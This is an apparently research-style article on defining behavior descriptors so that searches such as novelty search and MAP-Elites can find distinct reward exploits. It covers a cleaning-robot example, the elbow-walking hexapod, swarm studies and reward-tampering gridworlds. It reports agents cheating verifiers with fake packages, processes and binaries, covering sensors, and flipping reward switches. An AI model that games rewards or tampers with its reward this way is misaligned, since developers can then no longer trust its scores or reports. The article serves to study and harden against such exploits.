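# Defining behavior descriptors for qualitatively different reward exploits

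## Reward exploits and the measurements used to tell them apart

A reward exploit is behavior that scores highly on a reward function, the scoring rule developers use to train and test an artificial agent, without doing what the function's designer wanted. A single reward function often allows several exploits that work in unrelated ways, so anyone who searches for exploits automatically needs a rule for when two of them count as different. The usual rule compares behavior descriptors, which are short lists of measurements of what the agent did, such as how far a robot travelled or how many objects it moved. Behaviors count as the same kind if these measurements match and as different kinds if they are far apart.

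The proxy reward is the score that training or search actually maximizes, and the intended objective is what the designer wanted that score to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a household robot. Its designer wants a clean house with everything in its place, but the robot's explicit objective is to minimize visible clutter, which it could do by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Amodei and co-authors gave an earlier version of this example in 2016. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells it, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its cameras, or make messes to clean up.

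Skalse and co-authors gave a formal definition in 2022, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. A proxy reward r̂ is hackable with respect to the intended objective r* if there are policies (ways of choosing actions) π and π′ such that r̂(π) > r̂(π′) while r*(π) < r*(π′). That is, the proxy gives a higher reward to the policy that does worse on the intended objective. This definition establishes whether an exploit exists, but not how many there are.

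### Why a tester wants several exploits

An optimizer that maximizes a proxy reward returns the best-scoring behavior it can find, and a second run will often return much the same behavior. A developer who fixes the reward against that behavior learns little about other exploits. This problem arises in the environments that companies now use to train language-model agents, where a program called a verifier checks the agent's work and assigns the reward. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks. They told three frontier models to cheat, without showing them the verifier's source code. A language-model judge, with human auditing, identified 3,632 cheating runs across 409 environments, or 22 percent of the tasks. In one task, independent attacks using fake packages, fake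 processes and fake binaries all succeeded, so a fix for any one of them would have left the others open.

The audit averages almost nine cheating runs per exploitable environment, but those runs may have used different mechanisms or all the same one. Papers also define "exploit" differently. Zeng and colleagues use the word for the mechanism that bypasses the verifier, whereas *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses it for a single successful instance. Testers need to count mechanisms, because a good repair closes a mechanism, but mechanisms are harder to count than successful instances. One could test whether two exploits share a mechanism by checking whether a single patch stops both, although *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that many patches address the visible wording of a reward and leave the mechanism in place.

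Some evidence suggests that searching for new attacks after each repair improves a verifier more than collecting many attacks on one version. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 102 tasks, using Claude Opus 5 as an attacker that could read the verifier's code. Before any repair, the attacker succeeded in 96.1 percent of attempts. Its success rate fell to 72.5 percent when they collected up to fifteen successful attacks against a fixed version and then made one repair, and to 63.1 percent when they alternated attacks and repairs. The alternating procedure also made more repairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the variety of the attacks. The result is consistent with their explanation that new attacks on a repaired verifier reveal bypasses that the old attacks had not used.

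In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) make the same case about ordinary failures. They argue that a test of a trained driving policy should look for varied faults rather than as many similar car crashes as possible. Varied faults show a developer the range of wrong decisions the policy can make, and give a rough measure of how much of its behavior the test has covered.

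A tester has to measure something other than the proxy reward to tell exploits apart. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proxy as a lossy compression of everything the designer cares about, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive exactly the same score. If the score does not separate good work from bad, there is no reason to expect it to separate two kinds of bad work.

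### Descriptors, novelty and archives

Let x be whatever the search varies, such as the weights of a neural network, a program, or a prompt. The experimenter runs x, records what happens, and reduces the record to M numbers. This gives a function b from the set of all x to ℝ^M, and b(x) is the behavior descriptor of x. Each of the M numbers is called an axis.

The function is necessarily many-to-one. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out that the space of possible x is usually huge or infinite, and that searching through behaviors is feasible only because many different x share a descriptor. But notably different behaviors can also end up with similar descriptors. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), who evolved controllers for groups of robots in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, call this conflation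 and warn that it can hinder the search for new behaviors.

Novelty search is the simplest algorithm built on a descriptor. It ignores the proxy reward and favors whatever differs from what has come before. For each candidate x it computes a novelty score

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(b(x), b(μᵢ)),

where μ₁, …, μ_k are the k nearest neighbors of x, by descriptor, among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviors. The distance is typically Euclidean. A high score means that x lies in a sparse region. In the version that Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, set out, each generation produces mutated copies of the current population, scores parents and offspring together, keeps the most novel of them as the next population, and adds a sample of the offspring to the archive. Other versions admit a behavior to the archive only if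 its score passes a threshold.

Quality-diversity search brings the reward back. It looks for many behaviors that differ in descriptor and that each score well for their kind. MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used algorithms of this type, divides descriptor space into a regular grid of cells and keeps one behavior per cell. Following the description in Mazouni and colleagues, the loop runs like this:

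1. Start with an empty grid and a batch of random candidates.
2. Run each candidate x, and record its reward and its descriptor b(x).
3. Find the cell that contains b(x). If the cell is empty, store x there. If it already holds a behavior, keep whichever of the two has the higher reward. The survivor is the cell's elite.
4. Pick some elites from the grid, make randomly modified copies of them, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

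The result is an archive of elites, and the share of its cells that are filled is the search's coverage. A filled cell may not hold an exploit, and the grid doesn't mark which ones do. Mazouni and colleagues stored the outcome of a separate pass-or-fail test with every entry and later filtered the archive by it. A tester of reward functions needs a similar check against the intended objective.

Fixed cells are convenient but not necessary. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes each language model in a population by a binary string recording which tasks it completed. It scores each model by its distance from the nearest models that perform better, so a weaker model survives if its pattern of successes is unusual. The choice of descriptor still determines which patterns count as unusual.

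### A cleaning robot with five behaviors

An invented example shows how much depends on the axes. A cleaning robot works in a room with 20 items of dirt. It earns one point each time an item leaves its camera's view. Its designer wants every item to go into the bin once and stay there. Suppose that five behaviors are available:

| Behavior | Proxy reward | Distance travelled | Items in the bin at the end |
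|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaning | 20 | 40 m | 20 |
| Covering the lens | 20 | 0 m | 0 |
| Facing the wall | 20 | 0 m | 0 |
| Sweeping dirt under a rug | 20 | 40 m | 0 |
| Tipping out the bin and collecting again | 60 | 120 m | 20 |

The last robot fills its bin, empties it onto the floor, and repeats until it has collected every item three times. Every behavior except honest cleaning is an exploit. Only tipping out the bin earns more points than perfect honest cleaning, so it is the only exploit that meets the strict definition of hackability when paired with honest cleaning. But a robot that honestly collects only 15 of the 20 items earns 15 points, and covering the lens also earns more than that under the proxy.

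Suppose first that the descriptor has one axis, the number of items in the bin, with one cell for each count from 0 to 20. Honest cleaning enters the cell for 20 items with a reward of 20. The tipping exploit later arrives with the same descriptor and a reward of 60, so MAP-Elites replaces honest cleaning with the exploit. To anyone who reads the archive by its axis, the exploit looks like a thorough cleaner. Covering the lens, facing the wall and sweeping under the rug all fall in the cell for 0 items, each with a reward of 20. If a new solution must score strictly higher to replace an elite, the cell keeps only the first of these three to arrive, and the archive holds two of the four exploits.

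Novelty search fails differently on the same axis. Once its archive contains honest cleaning, the tipping exploit lies at distance zero from that entry, so the search tends to pass over the exploit as a near repeat, however many points it earns.

Adding distance travelled as a second axis fixes much of this. Honest cleaning sits at (20 items, 40 m), tipping at (20 items, 120 m) and rug-sweeping at (0 items, 40 m), each in its own cell. Covering the lens and facing the wall both remain at (0 items, 0 m). The archive now holds four behaviors, three of them exploits, but it can never hold all four exploits, however long the search runs, because these two share a cell. The novelty score also fails to separate them. Suppose the archive contains honest cleaning, rug-sweeping and lens-covering, and k = 2. Tipping is 80 units from honest cleaning and about 82.5 from rug-sweeping, so it scores about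 81. Facing the wall is 0 units from covering the lens and 40 from rug-sweeping, so it scores 20, all of it from its distance to rug-sweeping, an unrelated behavior.

Merging occurs when two different exploits receive the same or nearly the same descriptor, as the two standstill exploits do, so that one can hide the other. An exploit can also merge with honest behavior, as tipping did with honest cleaning when the bin count was the only axis. Splitting is the reverse error, in which variants of one exploit receive different descriptors and count as several. The two-axis descriptor causes this error too. A robot that covers its lens and then wanders for 10, 20 or 30 metres still earns its 20 points by the same trick, yet it fills three more cells. If it wanders for 40 metres, it lands in the rug-sweeper's cell, so a single pair of axes can split an exploit and merge one of its variants with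 a different behavior.

Average camera brightness would distinguish a robot that covers its lens from one that faces a lit wall, but a designer would think to measure it only after thinking of the covered lens. Adding other measurements because they are easy to record does not solve this problem. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a robot in a maze, whose final position can be used to judge something about how well it navigates. Its final orientation cannot, because a robot can reach every orientation by spinning on the spot without exploring anything. In the cleaning example, compass heading would separate wall-facing robots by which wall they chose, but would still group them with any lens-covering robots pointing the same way.

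Gomes and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much detail a descriptor includes. Too little conflates different behaviors, and too much adds regions of behavior unrelated to the task. In one of their two robot tasks, some descriptors expanded the space so much that the search became less effective. However, Kistemaker and Whiteson review earlier experiments on a deceptive maze in which adding more axes caused no significant loss of performance.

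Their own paper defines precise counterparts of merging and splitting. Strong behavioral aliasing occurs when two candidates have the same descriptor but their mutated descendants have different chances of reaching a given reward, and overdiscrimination occurs when the descriptors differ but those chances are the same. Aliasing can be harmless or even useful if the chances are close, since it shrinks the space to search. These definitions suit someone who wants one good solution quickly, but a tester of reward functions would want to find both of two exploits with identical prospects, such as covering the lens and facing the wall, because they need different repairs.

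### No neutral measure of difference

A theorem by the pattern recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe is an obstacle to measuring the overall difference between two behaviors without choosing axes. A natural way to measure similarity is to count the properties two things share, with every property counting once. By this measure, an ugly duckling and a swan are exactly as similar as two swans, which is why Watanabe called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling.

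For example, let M be the yes-or-no predicate "the robot moves" and F be "the robot fills its bin". They are independent, so there are four complete descriptions: M and F, M and not F, F and not M, and neither. Each predicate built from M and F with "and", "or" and "not" corresponds to the set of descriptions under which it is true. Four descriptions have 2⁴ = 16 such sets, so there are 16 predicates, including the trivial ones that are always true or always false.

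Take honest cleaning, which satisfies M and F, and rug-sweeping, which satisfies M but not F. The predicates true of both are the sets that contain both descriptions. There are 2² = 4 of them:

- the robot moves
- the robot moves or fills its bin
- the robot moves or does not fill its bin
- the predicate that is true of everything

Now compare honest cleaning with covering the lens, which satisfies neither M nor F. Intuitively these have less in common. But they too share exactly four predicates:

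- the robot moves if and only if it fills its bin
- the robot moves or does not fill its bin
- the robot fills its bin or does not move
- the predicate that is true of everything

Any two behaviors with different complete descriptions share the same number of predicates. Blumson gives the general result in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* With n complete descriptions, there are 2ⁿ predicates, and each thing satisfies 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. Any two things that differ share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, and each satisfies another 2ⁿ⁻² that the other does not. If resemblance is the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two has, it is one third for any two things that differ.

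Blumson examines several ways of excluding properties such as "moves if and only if it fills its bin" on the grounds that they are not real, and finds that these do not easily avoid the problem. If only complete descriptions count as properties, two things that differ never share one, so every resemblance is zero. David Armstrong's influential theory, which lets properties be combined with "and" but not with "or" or "not", also makes resemblance constant. Blumson instead keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are.

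A behavior descriptor is a weighting of this kind. The bin-count axis gives full weight to one property and none to any other. The choice of units also affects the weighting. If distance is recorded in kilometres instead of metres, the tipping exploit lies only 0.08 units from honest cleaning, while rug-sweeping lies 20 units from it. A distance-based search would then almost merge tipping with honest cleaning, the pair that the second axis was meant to separate. The theorem still allows some weightings to be better than others. A tester who wants to know which repairs are necessary has a reason to weight the state of the lens heavily, but that reason comes from the purpose of the test, and someone has to supply it. 37steps, a site on pattern recognition, makes the same point that the method needs somebody with a good idea about which features to choose.

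### How much of the search a small exploit receives

Even if the chosen axes separate the exploits, the search may not reach all of them. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) claim on theoretical grounds in *Novelty search* that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in descriptor space. This is not obvious, because the algorithm cannot pick a descriptor and directly generate a behavior that has it. It can only alter x, for instance by mutation, and the relation between x and b(x) is complicated. The pressure toward sparse regions is supposed to even out the coverage of descriptor space.

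If the claim holds, an exploit's share of the search depends on how much of the reachable descriptor space it occupies, not on its reward or on how many different x produce it. If the exploit occupies a fraction p of the space, it should appear about pN times in N evaluations, and the chance that it never appears is (1 − p)ᴺ. The maze experiments of Doncieux and colleagues used 200,000 evaluations (1,000 generations of 200 offspring) and a grid of 2,500 cells (50 × 50), which are realistic sizes. Under perfectly uniform sampling, and if every cell were reachable, an exploit confined to one cell would appear about 80 times. If the grid had a third axis with 50 divisions and the exploit occupied only one of them, the expected number would drop to 1.6, and the chance of missing the exploit entirely would be about 20 percent.

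Adding axes helps separate exploits but makes narrow ones harder to hit. Splitting one exploit across many descriptor values also uses up evaluations, besides inflating the count. The lens-covering robot that wanders occupies the whole edge of the space where the bin is empty, and uniform sampling gives that edge a proportional share of evaluations. Uniform sampling doesn't help when different exploits merge at the same point, either. The search will visit (0 items, 0 m) as often as any other point, but whether it finds a covered lens or a wall there depends on which one mutation produces more easily. A designer can stretch an axis to give an exploit more room, but only after suspecting that exploit. Even so, a search over hand-chosen axes has found behaviors its designers had not foreseen, such as a robot walking on its elbows.

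It is less certain how uniformly real runs cover the behavior space. The 2019 model is asymptotic and was checked against one classical experiment. The 2020 study supports it indirectly. In all three of its simulated environments, the mutated offspring of novelty search populations came to spread widely and evenly over the grid, and continued to do so for the rest of the run. The archive seems to matter. *BR-NS* (2021) interprets earlier comparisons as indicating that novelty search covers the space more evenly when it measures novelty against an archive than when it compares only with the current population.

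However, Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, found that a simplified novelty search could stall in an unbounded five-dimensional space. The archive kept accepting new points, but they fell among the old ones and coverage of the space stopped improving. This happened within 500 generations in every configuration with a separate population. The result does not refute the uniform-sampling claim, because Wiegand measured distance between the candidates themselves, not their behavior descriptors, and used an unbounded space, whereas the maze and the cleaning robot have limits. It is still a reason to treat the 20 percent above as optimistic, since a stalled search may never reach a small cell far from where it began.

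## Hand-chosen axes and the robot that walked on its elbows

The elbow-walking robot was a by-product of research on recovering from damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to recover within minutes after losing a leg or a motor. They planned to build a large archive of different walking gaits in simulation before anything broke, so that a damaged robot could try a few promising gaits until it found one that still worked. They introduced the MAP-Elites algorithm to build the archive and chose the archive's axes by hand.

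### Six axes for six feet

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers determine how its joints swing. The score is speed, which the simulator measures as the distance covered in a fixed direction in five seconds. For the descriptor, the simulator checks every 30 milliseconds which feet are on the ground. Let Cᵢ(t) be 1 if foot i touches the ground at time step t, and 0 if it does not. Over T time steps, the value on axis i is

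bᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ Cᵢ(t),

which is the share of the time that foot i spends on the ground. A gait that never puts down the front left foot has a zero on one of the six axes.

These axes suit the archive's purpose. If the robot loses its middle left leg, gaits that hardly use that leg are the natural ones to try, and the descriptor groups them together. In one example that Cully and colleagues illustrate, many of the gaits that stayed fast after the robot lost that leg came from this part of the archive.

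Each axis has five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Building one archive took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks on a 16-core computer. In a separate test with 20 million trials, MAP-Elites filled a median of 12,968 cells, or 83 percent, counting any gait, however slow. Random sampling with the same number of trials filled 55 percent, and its gaits averaged 0.06 metres per second, compared with 0.22 for MAP-Elites.

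### The cell for zero contact

One corner cell of the grid is for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet touches the ground. The team thought this cell was impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites filled it, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

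The robot begins each trial on its feet, but the researchers excluded the first few tenths of a second to measure the settled gait and not the starting position. The cells are also coarse, so if the program rounded each value to the nearest of the five, a foot could spend up to an eighth of the trial on the ground and still count as zero.

Nothing in a search on speed alone would have preserved this gait. Such a search compares every gait with every other, and the fastest ones in the 20-million-trial test reached about 0.40 metres per second. A robot that has just tipped onto its back and is scraping along the floor is slower than that, so the search drops it before further mutations can improve it. In MAP-Elites the same robot competes only with other gaits in the zero-contact cell. The algorithm keeps the first gait to reach that cell, even if it barely moves, and can then mutate it into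 something faster. This argument rests on how the algorithms work, not on a direct test. Lehman and colleagues do not give the elbow gait's speed, and the coverage experiment compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, not with a search for speed.

The descriptor therefore had a cell for the gait, although MAP-Elites does not aim for any particular cell. The gait also met only the literal definition of the descriptor, which was meant to capture how much the robot uses each leg. Cully and colleagues describe the axes as the time each leg is in contact with the ground, but only the feet counted, even though the elbows are part of the legs and were on the ground. Anyone reading the archive by its axes would think this cell holds a way of moving without legs, when it actually holds a way of walking on them upside down.

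Whether elbow walking is a reward exploit depends on the intended objective. The robot does cover ground, so its speed score is accurate, and Lehman and colleagues list the gait among valid solutions that nobody expected, separately from their cases of badly specified scores and software bugs. But the archive was for a physical robot, which estimates its speed with a depth camera mounted on top of its body. Cully and colleagues mention that when damage makes the robot flip over, the estimate can be wrong by several metres, and they set impossible readings to zero. An upside-down gait would probably cause this problem every time. If the designer wants a gait that the real robot can use and measure, elbow walking scores on the proxy but fails the objective. Neither the simulated speed nor the six contact axes showed this failure, but an axis for which way up the robot was would have.

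### Recovery from damage and the stock of gaits

Cully and colleagues also tested whether their choice of axes mattered. In simulation, they built archives with ten other hand-designed descriptors, including the tilt of the body, the energy spent by each leg, the force on each foot and the angle of each lower leg. They added a random descriptor, made of six axes drawn from the 63 in the whole collection, to imitate a designer with no insight into the problem. They then removed each of the six legs in turn and recorded the fastest gait the robot found after 17 trials and after 150. Each hand-designed descriptor went through 480 such tests, and the random one through 1,200. Some of the median speeds, in metres per second, were:

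| Descriptor | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Foot contact (the original) | 0.241 | 0.277 |
| Deviation from a straight, steady path | 0.241 | 0.287 |
| Total force on each foot | 0.237 | 0.299 |
| Each foot's share of the force | 0.204 | 0.266 |
| Six random axes | 0.232 | 0.274 |

After 17 trials, every alternative was within 17 percent of the original descriptor, and the random axes were about 4 percent slower. Cully and colleagues conclude that the choice of axes is not critical for good results, and the evidence supports this well for recovery from a missing leg.

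A tester of reward functions instead wants to know whether the choice of axes changes which gaits the search keeps. The speed comparison cannot show this, because recovery requires only one gait that works on five legs, and two archives could each contain such a gait while sharing few others. The paper does not report whether elbow walking reappeared under any of the alternative descriptors.

Judging by its definition, the body-tilt descriptor could have lost the gait. Its six axes record how often the robot's pitch, roll and yaw are positive and how often they are negative, ignoring angles smaller than 0.5 percent of π radians (0.9 degrees). They do not record the size of the angle, so an upright robot that leans one degree to the left throughout a trial could get the same roll values as a robot lying on its back, rolled almost 180 degrees to the left. If their other values also matched,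 the two would share a cell, and the faster one would replace the other.

The same paper includes a case where the descriptor did limit which behaviors were available. Cully and colleagues built a second archive for an eight-joint robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the gripper's final position, on a grid of 200 by 100 cells, and the score favored poses that bent all the joints by similar angles. An arm with eight joints can reach most points in many different poses, but the archive kept only one pose per cell. The physical arm reached the bin in every run under 12 of 14 kinds of damage. Under the other two, its success rates were 60 and 80 percent, because the poses it needed were not in the archive. The researchers blame this mainly on the descriptor, which they had chosen for its simplicity and which left out important ways the arm's behavior can vary.

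### Two axes or four for a swarm of robots

Gomes and colleagues' swarm-robot experiments tested more directly how axes affect the behaviors a search finds. In their harder task, five simulated robots share a charging station that holds one robot at a time. Each robot starts with 1,000 units of energy and uses 5 to 10 per second, so without recharging it lasts at most 200 seconds of the 250-second trial. The score weights the share of robots alive at the end at 90 percent and their average energy at 10 percent.

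The researchers ran novelty search with two descriptors. The smaller one had two axes, the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots, which are almost the same quantities as in the score. The larger one added the robots' average speed and their average distance from the station. The researchers ran each version 30 times for 400 generations and used the score only to judge the results.

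With two axes, the search consistently came close to the maximum score, and four or five robots survived in its best solutions. With four axes, its best scores were significantly lower, although they might have improved with more generations. A search on the score alone did well in 10 of its 30 runs, but in another 10 it never found a behavior that reliably kept even one robot alive.

The extra axes hurt the search because they were easy to explore without solving the task. A swarm can move fast or slowly, near the station or far from it, and every combination counts as new even if all the robots die. In almost all the regions that the four-axis search explored, at most one robot survived. The whole swarm often survived in only one region, which was among the least explored. This fits the idea that novelty search spreads its effort over the reachable descriptor space, since the extra axes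 mostly added failures to that space.

The two-axis descriptor also reduced the variety of solutions. In one successful strategy, a robot charges, moves a short distance away and stays almost still until its energy runs low again. Gomes and colleagues considered this one of the most interesting solutions, because slow robots use less energy. It was less common among the best solutions of the two-axis search than among those of the four-axis search. The two-axis descriptor did not record speed, so it could not distinguish this strategy from others that led to similar survival and energy.

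The descriptor also split single strategies into several. The two-axis search produced more varied descriptor values than the search on the score, but the best behaviors followed the same few patterns. Swarms that differed only in the energy level at which a robot entered or left the station looked alike, but they counted as different behaviors because their average energies differed. A tester who counted descriptor values would have overestimated the number of strategies and could still have missed the one in which robots wait. These findings about strategies come from watching the best solutions, and the paper does not give counts for each strategy.

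An easier task shows that having many axes is not harmful in itself. Seven robots had to gather into one cluster. One descriptor consisted of 50 readings, taken every five seconds, of the robots' average distance from their common center. Another consisted of 50 counts of separate clusters, taken at the same interval. The distance readings often led to robots that used the walls to find each other, and the cluster counts led to robots that followed one another in a moving file. A search on the score mostly settled on robots that circled until they met. All these strategies gathered the robots, and here the choice of axes did affect which ones emerged.

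The scores were slightly higher with the two sets combined into 100 axes. Distance and cluster count are closely related, because a swarm in many clusters is also spread out. The combined descriptor therefore treated fewer different behaviors as the same without making the search space much larger. On the charging task, by contrast, adding just two axes diverted the search.

Gomes and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting for score as well as novelty. In one method, a behavior could reproduce only if its score passed a threshold that rose over the generations. The other method weighted novelty at 75 percent and score at 25 percent. With four axes, both methods reached significantly higher scores than pure novelty search and still found the same broad range of behaviors. In a search for reward exploits, the score would be the proxy. Favoring high proxy scores keeps the search away from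 behaviors that simply fail, without excluding exploits that already score well.

### Deriving the axes from a description of the task

Both robot studies relied on a researcher to think of the right measurements. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to make this choice depend less on intuition. Their procedure has five steps:

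1. The experimenter lists the groups of things in the task, such as the robots and the charging station. For each group the experimenter names the attributes that can change, such as position, speed and energy, and also supplies a way to measure distance between things.
2. At every time step, a program calculates the size of each group, the average of each attribute, how spread out each group is, and the average distance between groups.
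3. After the trial, the program takes the mean and the final value of each of these features and adds the length of the trial. In the charging task, 10 features give 21 axes.
4. It rescales each axis by subtracting the population's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the choice of units no longer matters.
5. It multiplies each axis k by the weight 0.25 + I(F; k), where I(F; k) is the mutual information between the score F and the axis.

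Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Here it is I(F; k) = H(F) − H(F | k), where H(F) is the uncertainty about the score and H(F | k) is the average uncertainty that remains once the value on axis k is known. It is zero if the axis carries no information about the score. The constant 0.25 keeps the search from ignoring such an axis completely.

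Gomes and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: the charging task, one in which robots escape through a closing gate, and one in which three predators chase one prey. They ran each method 20 times per task, and the novelty searches selected for both novelty and score. Every novelty search beat a search on score alone. Hand-chosen axes did slightly better than the derived and weighted ones on the charging and gate tasks. The weighting significantly improved the best scores only on the charging task, and the researchers say the reason is not evident.

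The weights looked sensible. On the charging task, average energy and the final number of living robots had the highest mutual information with the score, and the researchers had picked the same two axes by hand in the earlier study. Weighting made the search focus more on high-scoring behaviors, much like the search with hand-chosen axes. The unweighted search covered the space most evenly and explored one region that every other method had largely neglected.

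The method still depends on what the experimenter lists in the first step. For the invented cleaning robot, if the experimenter listed only the positions and speeds of the robot, the bin and the dirt, no axis would represent the state of the lens.

### Weights from a flawed score

The weighting also causes a problem when the score is a flawed proxy. Mutual information with the proxy shows which axes separate high-scoring behaviors from low-scoring ones, but a tester often needs to separate behaviors with the same score, either two exploits or an exploit and honest work.

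Suppose a population is split equally among four behaviors of the cleaning robot: honest cleaning, covering the lens, facing the wall, and tipping out the bin to collect the dirt again. The first three earn 20 points and tipping earns 60, so the uncertainty about the score is H(F) ≈ 0.81 bits. Suppose the experimenter did think of the lens, and one axis is 1 if it is covered and 0 if not. Only the tipping robot travels 120 metres, so distance travelled determines the score completely. That axis has a mutual information of 0.81 bits and a weight of 1.06. The state of the lens is a poor predictor of the score, with a mutual information of 0.12 bits and a weight of 0.37.

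The table shows how this affects two pairs of behaviors. The behaviors in each pair differ on only one of the three axes (distance, items in the bin and state of the lens). The gaps are in standard deviations before weighting, and the last column shows them multiplied by the weights.

| Pair | Axis that separates them | Gap before weighting | Gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the lens and facing the wall | State of the lens | 2.31 | 0.86 |
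| Honest cleaning and tipping out the bin | Distance travelled | 1.63 | 1.73 |

Before weighting, the two standstill exploits are further apart than honest cleaning and tipping. After weighting, they are half as far apart, so novelty search is more likely to treat one as a near repeat of the other. This happens because the proxy gives both the same reward, so the weighting gives very little weight to the axis that separates them.

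The weighting can also help. The tipping exploit earns more than the intended behavior, so the weighting emphasizes distance travelled, the axis that exposes the exploit. But the program calculates the weights from the current population, so it can emphasize such an axis only after the exploit has appeared. If every behavior in the population earns the same score, every axis has zero mutual information with the score, and the weighting doesn't change the axes' relative importance.

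A tester therefore has reason to leave the derived axes unweighted, or at least to run the search both ways and compare the archives. The unweighted search will waste more effort on behaviors that score badly, as the four-axis swarm search did, but a score threshold can remove many of those without shrinking the differences among the rest. A tester with an independent measure of the intended objective could also weight the axes by how closely each one relates to the gap between that measure and the proxy. Gomes and colleagues didn't need to try this, because they treated the score as a measure of success in all three tasks.

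## Task-specific and generic axes when agents can tamper with their reward

A generic descriptor records something that every agent has in every task, such as its sequence of actions, so the experimenter does not have to list what matters in a task, as the derived axes of Gomes and colleagues require. Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, compared generic and task-specific descriptors in two small simulated worlds where an agent can earn more by interfering with its reward than by doing its task.

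Researchers call this interference reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to bypass their intended objectives by shortcutting the reward signal. Nilsen takes two types of tampering from their work. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes its reward. In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information that goes into the rule, as the cleaning robot does when it covers its lens. Each of the two worlds contains one type.

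### Two worlds with a hidden safety score

Both worlds come from a suite DeepMind released for AI safety research. Each is a grid in which the agent moves up, down, left or right at each of 100 steps. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. The agent earns a visible reward, which is the proxy. The program also computes a safety score, which represents the intended objective and is hidden from the agent and the search algorithm. An agent whose reward exceeds its safety score has earned some of that reward in an unintended way.

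In the rocks and diamonds world, the agent can push one diamond and three rocks around the grid. At each step it earns a point if the diamond is in a marked goal area and loses a point for every rock there. Two other squares are switches. Stepping on the diamond switch reverses the sign of the diamond's points, and stepping on the rock switch does the same for the rocks. If d is the number of diamonds in the goal (0 or 1) and r is the number of rocks (0 to 3), the reward F and the safety score S at step t are

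Fₜ = Θ_D · d + Θ_R · r and Sₜ = d − r,

where Θ_D starts at 1 and Θ_R at −1. The formulas give these values for a single step:

| Objects in the goal | Rock switch used | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | No | 1 | 1 |
| Three rocks | No | −3 | −3 |
| Three rocks | Yes | 3 | −3 |
| Diamond and three rocks | Yes | 4 | −2 |

Nilsen gives the maximum reward for an episode as 300, which the agent gets by using the rock switch and then pushing everything into the goal. The agent gets the maximum safety score, 93, by pushing in the diamond and ignoring everything else. Using the diamond switch never helps the agent, because it makes the diamond's points negative.

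In the tomato watering world, the agent waters dry plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is 0.02 points per step for each plant that appears watered, and the safety score is 0.02 points per step for each plant that is actually watered. When the agent stands on one square, all the plants appear watered to it, even dry ones. Nilsen compares this to a robot putting a bucket over its head. An agent that walks straight to the square and stays there earns the maximum reward of 54.19, while agents trained on the safety score generally reach a safety score of about 15.

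### Object positions, watered plants and action sequences

Nilsen used these descriptors:

| World | Type | Axes | Grid for MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks and diamonds | Task-specific | Final positions of the diamond and of each rock | 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 |
| Tomato watering | Task-specific | Number of plants watered, number of different squares visited | 100 × 36 |
| Both | Generic | The action taken at each of the 100 steps | None |
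| Both | Generic, for MAP-Elites only | Number of moves down, up, left and right | 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 |

An object in the rocks and diamonds world can end up on any of 30 squares, so the position descriptor has 30⁴ = 810,000 possible values. Dividing these among 10,000 cells puts 81 in each cell (Nilsen's figure of 810 appears to be a slip). Nilsen deliberately left out whether the agent used a switch, because a designer in the real world would not know that tampering was possible.

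The position descriptor can therefore merge different behaviors. Two agents that leave all three rocks in the goal have the same descriptor even if only one used the rock switch, and MAP-Elites keeps the tamperer because its reward is higher. But if only the diamond is in the goal, neither switch can improve on the honest reward, so MAP-Elites can keep an honest agent over tamperers that leave the same arrangement. The descriptor also splits behaviors because it tracks each rock separately. Three rocks on the same three squares can produce six descriptors, depending on which rock is on which square.

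The generic descriptor that records every action has 4¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. MAP-Elites cannot use it because the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of axes. Nilsen cites an estimate that a grid with 50 axes would need 4,096 terabytes of memory just for the pointers to its cells, which matches a grid with only two divisions per axis and four bytes per pointer. With the same divisions and pointer size, 100 axes would need 2⁵⁰ times as much memory.

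A program could save memory by storing only the filled cells, but the grid would still be useless. A million evaluations can fill at most a million cells. An agent would compete only with agents that had taken exactly the same 100 actions, so the archive would keep almost every distinct sequence, however badly it scored.

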